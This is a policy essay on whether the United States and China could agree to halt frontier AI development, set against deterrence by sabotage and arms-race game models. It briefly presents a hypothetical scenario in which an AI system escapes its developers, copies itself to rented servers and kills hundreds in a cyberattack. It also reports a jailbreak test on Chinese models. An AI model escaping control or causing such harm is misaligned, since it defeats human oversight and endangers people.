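The paper dismisses a voluntary moratorium as "more an aspiration than a viable plan", partly because armed forces want some of the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, such as hacking, and partly because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly say in their later essay that wary rivals would be unlikely to accept voluntary halts without a reliable means to detect and prevent violations.

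Their wider programme also assumes that AI development will continue. Its three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation covers chips, model weights and safeguards against misuse by terrorists. On competitiveness, they want the United States to use AI in its armed forces, make more chips at home, write clear laws for AI agents (which can act on a user's behalf), and limit political unrest caused by automation. In TIME they describe MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation. An American official could follow this advice and still want to stay ahead of China in every use of AI short of a bid for superintelligence.

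Yet if the threats worked, nobody would build superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that MAIM would replace a race with a "reciprocal slow down", in which each country slows its own development as well as its rival's. MIRI describes MAIM as a regime in which each state limits AI at home and uses the threat of sabotage to make its rival do the same. This comes close to the narrow halt that Katzke and Futerman want. The main disagreement is over what would keep such a halt in place. Katzke and Futerman rely on assurances that each side can check, while Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on each side's ability to sabotage the other's project.

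MIRI compares MAIM with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders. In 2023 he called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. Both plans involve the threat of force, but in Yudkowsky's, countries first agree to the moratorium and then use the threat to enforce it.

A MAIM standoff would become a broader halt if governments drew their red lines earlier. MIRI recommends basing them on the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily than progress in automated research. Earlier lines would also give sabotage more time to work. But such lines would prevent advanced AI altogether, along with some of its benefits. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep those benefits, so they have to accept a later line, closer to the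 danger.

It is less clear how long the standoff would last. The paper describes it as "not meant to persist for decades", and Hendrycks and Khoja hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that is easier to verify. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* accepts that threats of sabotage might arise by default and keep AI capabilities low for a time. With some changes, the arrangement could resemble the global off switch that MIRI favours. But the danger of building AI with the wrong goals would remain, so the agenda still recommends an internationally agreed halt.

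### From threats to an agreement

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". They argue that governments will not rush to build inspection systems without a strong reason, and that the prospect of sabotage would provide one. To avoid attacks on its data centres, a country might let inspectors in to show that it was not attempting a recursion. The inspections would reduce the need for spying, and the threat of sabotage would remain in case one side broke the rules. MIRI sees this argument as circular, because the threat is supposed to lead to inspections, but a state may need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

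*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a hypothetical scenario in which a threat leads to an agreement. In early 2026, an American company working with the government builds an AI system that can do almost all the work people can do remotely. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country has stolen the system. China fears that Americans will use it to reach superintelligence and threatens to go to war if development continues. To avoid a conflict that might become nuclear, the two governments agree to let China verify that American development is moving slowly.

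The agreement is "mostly one-directional", because China has too little computing power to need much monitoring. In return for its restraint, the United States avoids a war. China might also receive the previous generation of American models or a share of the economic gains. Scher and Thiergart consider this story plausible but do not claim that it is the most likely future.

The scenario is useful because neither government has to trust the other or care about humanity as a whole. But it ends in a slowdown rather than a complete halt, and it depends on a very large American lead. With a lead as small as today's, the United States would probably insist on inspecting Chinese data centres too. Such a deal would be more equal, but China would have to concede more than in the original scenario, where it gives up very little.

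In another of their scenarios, an accident leads to the agreement. An AI system escapes its developers, copies itself to rented servers and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The international community shuts down every copy and recognises that worse could follow. The United States and China then agree to restrict the size of new training runs, either slightly or to the point of halting them. Both governments want to slow down for their own safety, and they need verification mainly because each worries that the other will continue. In the war-threat scenario, the United States slows down because of what China might do, so it would have a reason to resume if it stopped believing the threat.

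A leading country might also try to prevent sabotage without slowing down. Patell and Guest examine whether the United States could persuade its rivals that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it gained the power to do so. Hendrycks and Khoja think such assurances would fail, and say that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest agree that reassuring rivals would be hard if everyone knew the United States was about to gain overwhelming power. A public promise normally works because breaking it damages a country's reputation, but that damage could seem trivial beside the gains from world domination. A future president might also have different intentions from the one who made the promise.

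They are more hopeful that a promise of restraint could work when rivals are uncertain. China might doubt that AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that Washington would use it to destroy the Chinese state. If Chinese leaders gave each of these an even chance, assuming the ones before it were true, they would see a one-in-eight risk. If an American promise not to destroy the Chinese state halved only the last probability, the risk would fall to one in sixteen, which might prevent an attack. The United States could make the promise more believable by writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern how its AI models behave. But none of this would protect China from an American system that escaped human control, so a Chinese government that feared this would still have a reason to threaten the project.

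## The view that rivalry makes both sides race

Sceptics of a mutual halt often accept that racing is dangerous, but doubt that either government would keep a promise to stop, because each would gain so much by breaking it. Aschenbrenner gave an early and influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected China to make an all-out effort to build superintelligence once its leaders understood the stakes, and concluded that a clear American lead would be safer than a treaty.

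### Why a treaty might not hold

His chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". Governments will not restrict AI until they take it seriously. A government that fears AI could escape control might sign a treaty, but it will probably also believe that AI could bring military and economic dominance, which would tempt it to break the treaty.

Aschenbrenner compares AI with nuclear weapons to explain why countries would break an agreement to halt. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to deep cuts but kept thousands of warheads each. Secretly building some more would not have let either side disarm the other, so neither had much to gain by cheating. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, because the first country to rebuild even a small arsenal could threaten everyone else. Aschenbrenner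 thinks a halt to AI would resemble total nuclear disarmament. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, a country might win by starting a secret crash programme, and the temptation to do so would be too strong for the agreement to last.

This reasoning is strongest for a halt just before superintelligence, the period Aschenbrenner has in mind. If both countries stopped much earlier, a cheater might need years to gain a decisive advantage. A rival that noticed within months could restart its own work before the cheater gained much.

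### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner would prefer the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years and spend part of it on safety. They might delay development by six months while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, or move much of their computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. A two-month lead would be too short for either. Once the United States was certain to win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

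Anthropic has since made a similar case in *2028* (2026), which urges the American government to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter chip controls and action against distillation. Anthropic warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. It also expects safety talks with China to go better if the United States is far ahead. The company would benefit commercially from measures that hold back its Chinese competitors, but people with no such interest share its worry about a close race.

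But the race is already close. The American lead in public models is three to eight months, well short of what either Aschenbrenner or Anthropic wants. An American attempt to widen it gives China a reason to speed up, and until the attempt succeeds, the United States has little time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner says a two-month lead would leave no margin at all.

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the United States has about a ten-to-one advantage over China in computing power, worth one or two years of progress. It estimates that rules on testing and disclosure would add 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model, reducing the advantage only to about 9.8 to one. Selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about two to one.

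In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America's advantage in computing power would let its companies slow down without falling behind. He estimates that one leading American company has 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. The American company could match its counterpart's pace with a fraction of its chips and use the rest for safety and security. By contrast, he thinks a lead in models is illusory if China can steal or copy them overnight.

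If Parrack is right, the United States could slow down considerably without a treaty. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), now wants AI to improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up, but still warns that refusing to build it could leave it to authoritarian powers. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that this plan would hurt America's chances of reaching superintelligence first and of producing the open-weight models on which other countries build. He notes that people downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months.

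A country's lead is also hard to use for a pause when several companies share it. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and one between a handful of companies. An American company that paused for six months might lose its place to another American company long before China caught up. Aschenbrenner's solution was a government-led project that would bring the companies together and protect their work from spies.

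That project has not appeared. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls run counter to the security effort he expected. Aschenbrenner has since become an investor, and Fortune (2025) attributes his rise partly to enthusiasm for AI and the idea of an arms race with China. His argument for a lead still depends on a government being willing to protect that lead and then use some of it for safety.

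### The advantage a moratorium might give China

In October 2025, James Pethokoukis, writing for the American Enterprise Institute, responded to the Statement on Superintelligence by warning that a moratorium would benefit China. He also objected that it would "delay innovation" and "empower bureaucracies", as quoted in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven.

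Those two drawbacks would remain even if China faithfully observed a halt too. A mutual halt would delay innovation, and it would probably need a larger bureaucracy than a unilateral one, because somebody would have to inspect data centres in both countries. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2026), another Washington think tank, emphasised the lost benefits when members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligence in September 2026. Its president, Daniel Castro, said that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for American families.

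Astral Codex Ten points out that most people who want to pause AI want a mutual pause. The warning about China therefore counts against their proposal only if China would refuse to sign, or would sign and cheat.

### The "suicide region"

Fear of uncontrolled AI might not be enough to stop either government. *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. The article argues that a government might make a product with a 50% chance of exploding, though a business normally would not, because everyone would suffer from a catastrophe but only the winner would enjoy supremacy. Each government would even have a reason to launch an unfinished system to be first.

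A numerical example shows how this works. Suppose the United States values victory at 100, a mutual halt at 60, defeat at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance of catastrophe if either country races, and the same chance if both do. If both race and avoid catastrophe, each is equally likely to win. The expected American payoffs are then:

| | China halts | China races |
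|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 60 | 10 |
| **US races** | 50 | 30 |

If China races, the United States faces the same danger whatever it does. Racing at least gives it a chance of victory, so 30 beats 10. This holds however high the shared danger is, as long as catastrophe is not certain. But if China halts, the United States does better to halt too, because racing would create a new danger.

With these numbers the suicide region is a trust dilemma, and fear of the rival keeps both countries racing only while each expects the other to race. A smaller danger would make a halt harder to reach. If the chance of catastrophe were below 40%, racing alone would be worth more than 60, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. If a second project raised the chance of catastrophe to 90%, racing against China would be worth only 6, and the United States would do better to hold back.

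The Lowy Institute article concludes that trust cannot end the race and that governments would have to change the structure of the game to end it. It does not recommend racing. The same imbalance can also lead people to support a ban. In *The perpetual technological cage*, a signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence explains that, without a global consensus, everyone would share the risks of superintelligence but not its benefits.

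### Payoffs, trust, detection and third countries

Sceptics often combine four claims: that racing is better whatever the rival does, that the rival cannot be trusted, that nobody could detect its cheating, and that a third country would take the lead. Each claim needs different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

The case for racing holds that a country does better to race whatever its rival does. That is true only if winning is worth the risk of losing control of AI, which *The Selfish Moratorium* calls the argument's hidden assumption. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the value of winning, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has asserted without demonstrating that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous.

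Trust depends on what a government intends and how it has behaved before. *Stop the AI Pause*, an earlier American Enterprise Institute argument against a halt, points out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced ahead with developing them. The case shows that a great power may sign an agreement and secretly break it. But the treaty had no inspection system, so the case is better evidence against relying on promises than against an agreement with inspections.

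Evidence about China's AI companies is less direct. Anthropic reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cites an American government test in which testers used a common trick to get around models' safeguards. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese developers therefore appear to take fewer precautions, but this is weak evidence of whether Beijing would break a treaty.

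China may not even be trying to reach superintelligence first. A post on Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China accepts models one or two years behind America's and tries to win by putting AI into robots, drones and factories. The post also says that Chinese leaders mostly do not believe in superintelligence. If so, they have less reason to race for it, but also little reason to let foreign inspectors in to prevent it. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) therefore argues that advocates of AI safety need to make China "properly scared" as well.

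Chinese leaders have their own reasons to suspect that an American offer to halt would be meant to preserve an American lead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to offer a deal only when China can no longer win, and Anthropic wants to secure a long American lead before then.

Even a hostile government may keep an agreement if it expects to be caught breaking it, and whether it would be caught is a technical question. Aschenbrenner himself expects the largest computing cluster to need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of American electricity production, which would be hard to hide. But he also attributes at least half of AI progress to better algorithms, and thinks a researcher could explain the most important ones in an hour-long call. Those would be much easier to hide. The risk of undetected cheating therefore depends on how much dangerous progress is possible without new hardware.

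The objection about third countries would still apply even if the United States and China trusted and inspected each other. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* warns that a Western ban would drive research to less regulated parts of the world. Aschenbrenner worries about Russia, North Korea and Iran, and says a "rogue upstart" could upset a disarmament agreement just as a cheating member could.

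For now, no third country is close to taking over. Anthropic describes China as the only country besides the United States with well-resourced, highly talented laboratories working near the frontier. Aschenbrenner expects smaller powers to obtain superintelligence mainly by stealing it, but during a mutual halt there would be none to steal. They would have to build it themselves, which would require large numbers of advanced chips.

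The danger would grow if the halt lasted long enough for better algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* therefore argues that a ban must cover every country and be verified. Aschenbrenner also wants to stop other countries from building dangerous AI, but he expects the United States to have superintelligence when it enforces the rules. Under a mutual halt, Washington and Beijing would have only existing tools, such as chip controls and sanctions, though they could use them together.

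## Does fear of losing control outweigh fear of losing the race?

Advocates of racing and advocates of a mutual halt agree that a government should fear both losing to a rival and losing control of AI, but they disagree about which fear should decide its policy. Several researchers have built mathematical models that show how much worse than defeat a loss of control would have to be for a selfish government to prefer stopping.

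Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this kind in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that each competitor in the model chooses its level of safety, and more safety lowers its score in the race. Each competitor therefore has a reason to cut safety, and doing so gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs.

Roussel and colleagues build on that model, but their governments can only race or pause, instead of choosing from a continuous range of safety levels. They also allow for a catastrophe that harms a country more than victory would benefit it.

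### How the model weighs the two fears

In this model, pausing means stopping for a time to make AI as safe as possible. One country eventually builds superintelligence first, even if both pause. Each country ends up with a safe win, a safe loss (the rival wins and keeps control of its system) or a catastrophe that ruins both. Five quantities determine what each government prefers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Range |
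|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth | 0 at parity, with no upper limit |
| W | Winner's advantage: how much better a safe win is than a safe loss | 0 to 1, where 1 means the winner takes everything |
| C | Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1 | Can exceed 1 |
| σ | Uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires | Above 0 |
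| s | Safety level: the chance that a winner keeps control of its system | 1 for pausing, 0.85 for racing |

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C. If s is a country's own safety level and r is its rival's, its expected payoff is:

P(win) × [s − (1 − s)C] + P(lose) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

The first bracket covers the case where the country wins, getting 1 if it keeps control and −C if it does not. The second covers the case where its rival wins.

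If both countries make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing while the rival pauses improves a country's chance of winning, because precautions take time. The size of the improvement depends on B = (1 − s)/σ.

When W is 1 and a safe loss is worth 0, a C of 1 means catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, and a C of 0 means losing control is no worse than losing the race. Rulers who cared only about staying in power might put C at 0, since either outcome could end their rule. Rulers who also cared whether their people survived would put C much higher.

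### How large the fear must be

A government prefers to pause beside a pausing rival when C is above its *cooperation threshold*:

W(1 − e^(−B))L / (1 − s) − 1

It prefers to pause even against a racing rival when C is above its *unilateral threshold*:

sW(e^B − 1)L / (1 − s) − 1

L is the chance that the rival would win if both made the same choice. L differs between the leader and the follower, so the two formulas give four thresholds.

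Suppose the countries are level, the winner takes everything (W = 1), s is 0.85 for a racing country and σ is 0.1. Then B is 1.5 and L is 0.5. For both countries, the cooperation threshold is about 1.6 and the unilateral threshold is about 8.9.

The cooperation threshold is the level of harm from catastrophe at which the expected loss from racing equals the expected gain. If both countries pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. Racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance to about 82%, a gain of 0.318 if victory is worth 1. But a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.123. Catastrophe would take away the country's victory and do further harm C, so the expected loss is 0.123 × (1 + C). This loss exceeds the gain when C is above about 1.6.

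Pausing while the rival keeps racing achieves much less. It cuts the country's chance of winning from 50% to 18%, but lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, because the rival will probably win with its less safe system. Only a government that feared losing control far more than losing the race would accept that.

With C at 3, between the two thresholds, the payoffs form a trust dilemma:

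| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.19, 0.33 |
| **US races** | 0.33, −0.19 | −0.03, −0.03 |

The United States is better off pausing if it sees at least a 48% chance that China will pause too. Otherwise it races, even though a mutual race has a negative expected payoff. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls this the "suicide region", as does the Lowy Institute article.

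### What a lead changes

Now suppose one country is ahead by 0.2. If both make the same choice, the leader has an 88% chance of winning and the follower 12%. The follower has little to lose by breaking a mutual pause, and racing alone would raise its chance to 38%. The leader can risk pausing, because it would still have a 62% chance of winning if the follower raced.

| Lead (Δ) | Leader's cooperation threshold | Follower's cooperation threshold | Leader's unilateral threshold | Follower's unilateral threshold |
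|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 13.4 |
| 0.2 | Below 0 | 3.6 | 1.35 | 16.4 |

The model has four possible results, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds. Which one occurs depends on where C falls among these thresholds. In *Preemption* both countries race, and in *Safe Harmony* both pause. In *Trust* they face the trust dilemma, and in *Subversion* the leader pauses while the follower races.

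| Cost of lost control (C) | Parity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preemption | Preemption | Preemption |
| 2.5 | Trust | Preemption | Subversion |
| 3 | Trust | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 | Trust | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |
| 10 | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony | Safe Harmony |

Parity therefore makes a mutual pause possible at a lower level of fear, because neither country is so far behind that it must gamble, but it also keeps the mutual race stable until C reaches 8.9. With a lead of 0.2, a mutual pause requires more fear, but it becomes the only stable outcome once C passes 3.6, because the leader will pause whatever the follower does and the follower prefers to join it.

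A modest lead can make a joint halt harder than either parity or a large lead would. Preemption covers the widest range of C at a lead (Δ) of about 0.13, where the leader has a 79% chance of winning. Racing is then the only stable outcome for any C below 3.1, compared with 1.6 at parity. The follower is far enough behind to want to cheat, but still close enough that the leader can't ignore it. The model doesn't provide a way to convert months into Δ, so the American lead of three to eight months could be above or below 0.13.

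Parity also leaves less time to respond to cheating. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates that a follower six months behind might need 12 months to catch up with a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it had as much computing power as the leader.

A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, so that a safe loser still gets 0.3, the thresholds at parity drop to 0.8 and 5.9. With a lead of 0.2, the follower's cooperation threshold drops from 3.6 to 2.2 and the leader's unilateral threshold drops from 1.35 to about 0.65, so at C = 3 Subversion becomes Safe Harmony.

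A smaller concession would be enough. In the Subversion case with C = 3, racing instead of joining the pause gains the follower only 0.03 but lowers the leader's payoff by 0.43. The follower would pause if it could count on 13% of the value of victory after a safe loss. The leader could offer this and still be much better off than if the follower raced, but the follower would have to believe that a country with superintelligence would keep its word.

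Greater uncertainty also favours pausing. With σ at 0.2, the thresholds at parity fall to 0.8 and 2.2, so at C = 3 each country would pause whatever the other did. Roussel and colleagues interpret σ partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In their formula, however, the two countries' chances of winning always add up to one, so one of them always builds it. σ therefore measures how much luck decides the winner. Doubt about whether anyone could win might further weaken the case for racing, but this model does not show by how much.

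### A careful finish or a halt

The leader's willingness to pause depends heavily on the assumption that someone still wins the race. With a lead of 0.2, the leader values a mutual pause at 0.88 because it expects that it will probably reach superintelligence first and safely. Such a pause is closer to a careful finish to the race than to a halt that keeps both countries where they are.

If a mutual halt instead gave each country 0.5, whichever was ahead, and the model's other numbers stayed the same, the follower would accept at any C, since racing alone would bring it at most 0.32. The leader would accept only if C exceeded about 2.2. The leader is now the reluctant country, which is consistent with Goldstein and Salib's argument for a truce between equals.

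The same assumption affects the leader's low unilateral threshold. A country that had stopped training would not have a 62% chance of beating a rival that was still racing. The 1.35 figure therefore supports a leader slowing down on its own more than it supports a leader stopping.

### Two simpler models

The RAND model from Abraham and colleagues has no separate figures for the probability and severity of catastrophe. The country that builds artificial general intelligence first gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when:

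(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2, the left side is 24, which is the expected gain, before subtracting c, from accelerating while the other country stays cautious. Mutual caution gives each country 60. If c is 20, a country that accelerates alone gets 64, so both accelerate. If c is 30, accelerating alone gives only 54, and the game becomes what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the structure of a trust dilemma.

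*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a mutual halt differently. If neither country builds superintelligence, both get a payoff of 0. A country that builds alone wins unless it loses control. Defeat is as bad as victory is good, and losing control is a catastrophe *d* times as bad as defeat. Building alone is therefore worse than a mutual halt if the chance of losing control exceeds 1 / (1 + *d*).

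A 10% chance of catastrophe is enough to turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma if catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is 99 times as bad. The essay uses this result to answer Hunter Ash, a commentator who argued that deterrence could not work unless governments put the chance of doom well above 50%. The chance would have to be above 50% only if catastrophe were no worse than victory is good.

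In this model, the harm of defeat does not affect the dividing line. If China has halted, the United States cannot lose by halting too, so its only reason to break the agreement is the attraction of victory. Fear of losing the race still matters a great deal when a government suspects its rival is racing, but better information could relieve that fear.

In the other two models, fear of defeat can also undermine an agreement that both sides keep, because the rival might still win during a mutual pause and racing makes that less likely. An agreement removes this motive if it stops both countries from building superintelligence, but not if it only makes them proceed carefully.

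The two results are closer than their different scales suggest. At a 15% chance of losing control, the essay requires catastrophe to be about 5.7 times as bad as victory is good. On the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, with defeat at 0 and victory at 1, that is a C of about 2.3, compared with their 1.6 at parity. The remaining gap arises because their lone racer wins only 82% of the time. If it always won, their cooperation threshold would also be 2.3.

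In all three models, therefore, a country whose rival has stopped should stop too if the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds what it could gain by going on alone. The models differ when the rival is racing. In the RAND model and the essay's basic version, the country should then race too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a country that pauses still has some chance of finishing first with a safe system, so sufficiently frightened governments stop even if the rival races.

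A model's choice of payoffs can also rule out a halt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. A country that pauses alone can then only become less secure, because the formula omits the risk of losing control. The prisoner's dilemma follows from the assumption that relative power matters more than safety, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

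### How much depends on the 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%, but in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of bad and extremely bad outcomes combined was 31%. These figures concern the effects of advanced AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of how much danger racing adds.

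Changing the figure moves the two thresholds at parity in opposite directions:

| Risk from racing | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 21.3 |

A more dangerous race makes a mutual pause more attractive. It makes pausing alone less attractive because, in the model, every reduction in safety brings an equal gain in speed, so a rival that takes more risks is also harder to beat. But a country might take greater risks without going any faster. If the lone racer's chance of winning stayed at 82%, a 30% risk would lower the thresholds to 0.3 and 3.1. The finding that pausing alone requires extreme fear therefore depends partly on the assumption that reducing safety increases speed.

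The assumption that pausing removes all danger matters less. If a pause left a 5% risk and the speed advantage of racing shrank in proportion, the cooperation threshold at parity would rise only from 1.6 to 2.0.

Other researchers use far higher risks. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan considers a 75% and a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The higher figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At 75%, the LessWrong essay's game would be a trust dilemma even if catastrophe were only somewhat more than a third as bad as victory is good. Nobody has measured this risk, so the choice of figure largely reflects what the modeller already believes about how hard AI is to control.

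### One decision or many

A real government could change its policy many times before anyone built superintelligence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI developers who can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and danger arises only when the most capable AI gets ahead of it. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

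In their results, only racing is stable when the danger is low. Both racing and restraint are stable when the danger is moderate, and constant racing is no longer stable when it is high. Faster safety research favours restraint. So does patience, though a government facing an election may have little of it.

Their account of the follower is more encouraging than the one in Subversion. The leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, and then both advance no faster than safety knowledge allows. The follower's racing is harmless because it is only approaching a level the leader has already reached. In one example, a leader that slowed down for a rival that never stopped racing lost only about 1.5% of its expected payoff. With those numbers, a leader would lose little by slowing down to test a rival's intentions. It would lose far more if the follower could suddenly overtake it.

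Abraham and colleagues also extend their model to many rounds, and artificial general intelligence might arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns from AI. If its arrival seems distant, the threat of a permanent return to racing can keep both countries cautious, as long as they earn more in the meantime when both are cautious than when both accelerate. If its arrival seems close, the prize for being first matters more. Agreement should therefore be easier early on, provided each country can see what the other is doing.

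In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model a race between two developers. If each learns at once that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a certain level of danger. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until disaster, because a developer that stops cannot expect its rival to follow in time. If each thinks its rival is likely too irrational ever to stop, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium.

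People may also pay more attention to a rival than to the danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where a safe choice moved them forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward but increased the risk of a later setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose the unsafe option about as often when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%. They were much more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so.

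Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, as the models predict for a follower, although the statistical evidence for this was weaker. The experiment tests the fear of losing control only imperfectly, because the setback affected only the person who took the risks. But it gives some reason to doubt that a rise in C would change behaviour as smoothly as the formulas imply, especially once a race had begun.

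### Who decides, and what they believe

In the models, each country is a single player with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that American presidents also have elections to win, which can lead them to put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. A commenter on the LessWrong essay suggests that an elderly leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value an early victory far more than the country as a whole would.

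Even if a government feared losing control enough to want a halt, its companies could keep racing until it made them stop. In Gan's model of three competing laboratories, each gains from finishing first but bears only part of the danger it creates. When they race, they take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on research spending that maximised their joint payoff would stretch this to 69 months and, in the 75% scenario, cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The exact numbers depend on assumptions about the prize and the danger.

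For the same reason, it is hard to infer a country's preferences from what its company executives say. The LessWrong essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, and argues that cooperation with China should be possible by the companies' own reasoning. But governments would have to sign and enforce a halt, and they may judge the danger differently.

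A government acts on its own estimate of C, whatever the true value is. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear is growing, citing open letters, polls and new government institutes. Most of these come from the United States and Britain, so they are weak evidence of opinion in Beijing. In a companion essay, the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven accepts that the threshold for a moratorium may not have been crossed, since investment and official rhetoric suggest that the major powers still think the gains from racing outweigh the risks.

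If the two governments disagree about C, the less worried one can prevent a halt. Suppose the countries are level, and the United States puts C at 3 while China puts it at 1. China races whatever the United States does, because 1 is below its cooperation threshold of 1.6. Knowing this, the United States races too, although it would have joined a mutual pause. If China is also behind, it needs to be more worried than the United States does before it will pause, because the follower's cooperation threshold is higher.

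Shared fear of losing control is not enough for a joint halt if neither government knows the other is afraid. If China shared American fears, it would have good reason to make them known. But it would also want to seem afraid if it planned to race, because at parity and C = 3 it gets 0.33 if the United States pauses and −0.03 if both race.

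## Would a threat of sabotage work, and would it produce a halt?

A government that cannot tell whether its rival fears uncontrolled AI could threaten it with a more familiar danger, sabotage. Under MAIM, neither country tries to build superintelligence because each expects the other to sabotage the attempt. Critics have challenged almost every step of this reasoning, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to several of them in September 2025.

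Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, divides the argument into three claims in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true. The paper treats China as the saboteur because the United States is ahead, but the same logic would apply if the roles were reversed.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
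| China then acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25% chance that threats or attacks slow AI development by at least six months, so the chance of a full halt must be lower. The result would be 51% if each claim were 80% likely, and 12.5% if each were 50% likely. The claims affect one another, since China is less likely to act if it expects the United States to hit back. If American leaders expected China to act and expected to give way themselves, they might never start racing, and the threat would work without an attack.

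Recent evidence on the first claim is mixed. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Jacob Stokes finds that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. He also argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power, which might sometimes be unworkable. Chinese leaders who agreed with him would have little reason to attack American data centres.

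### Seeing a rival get close

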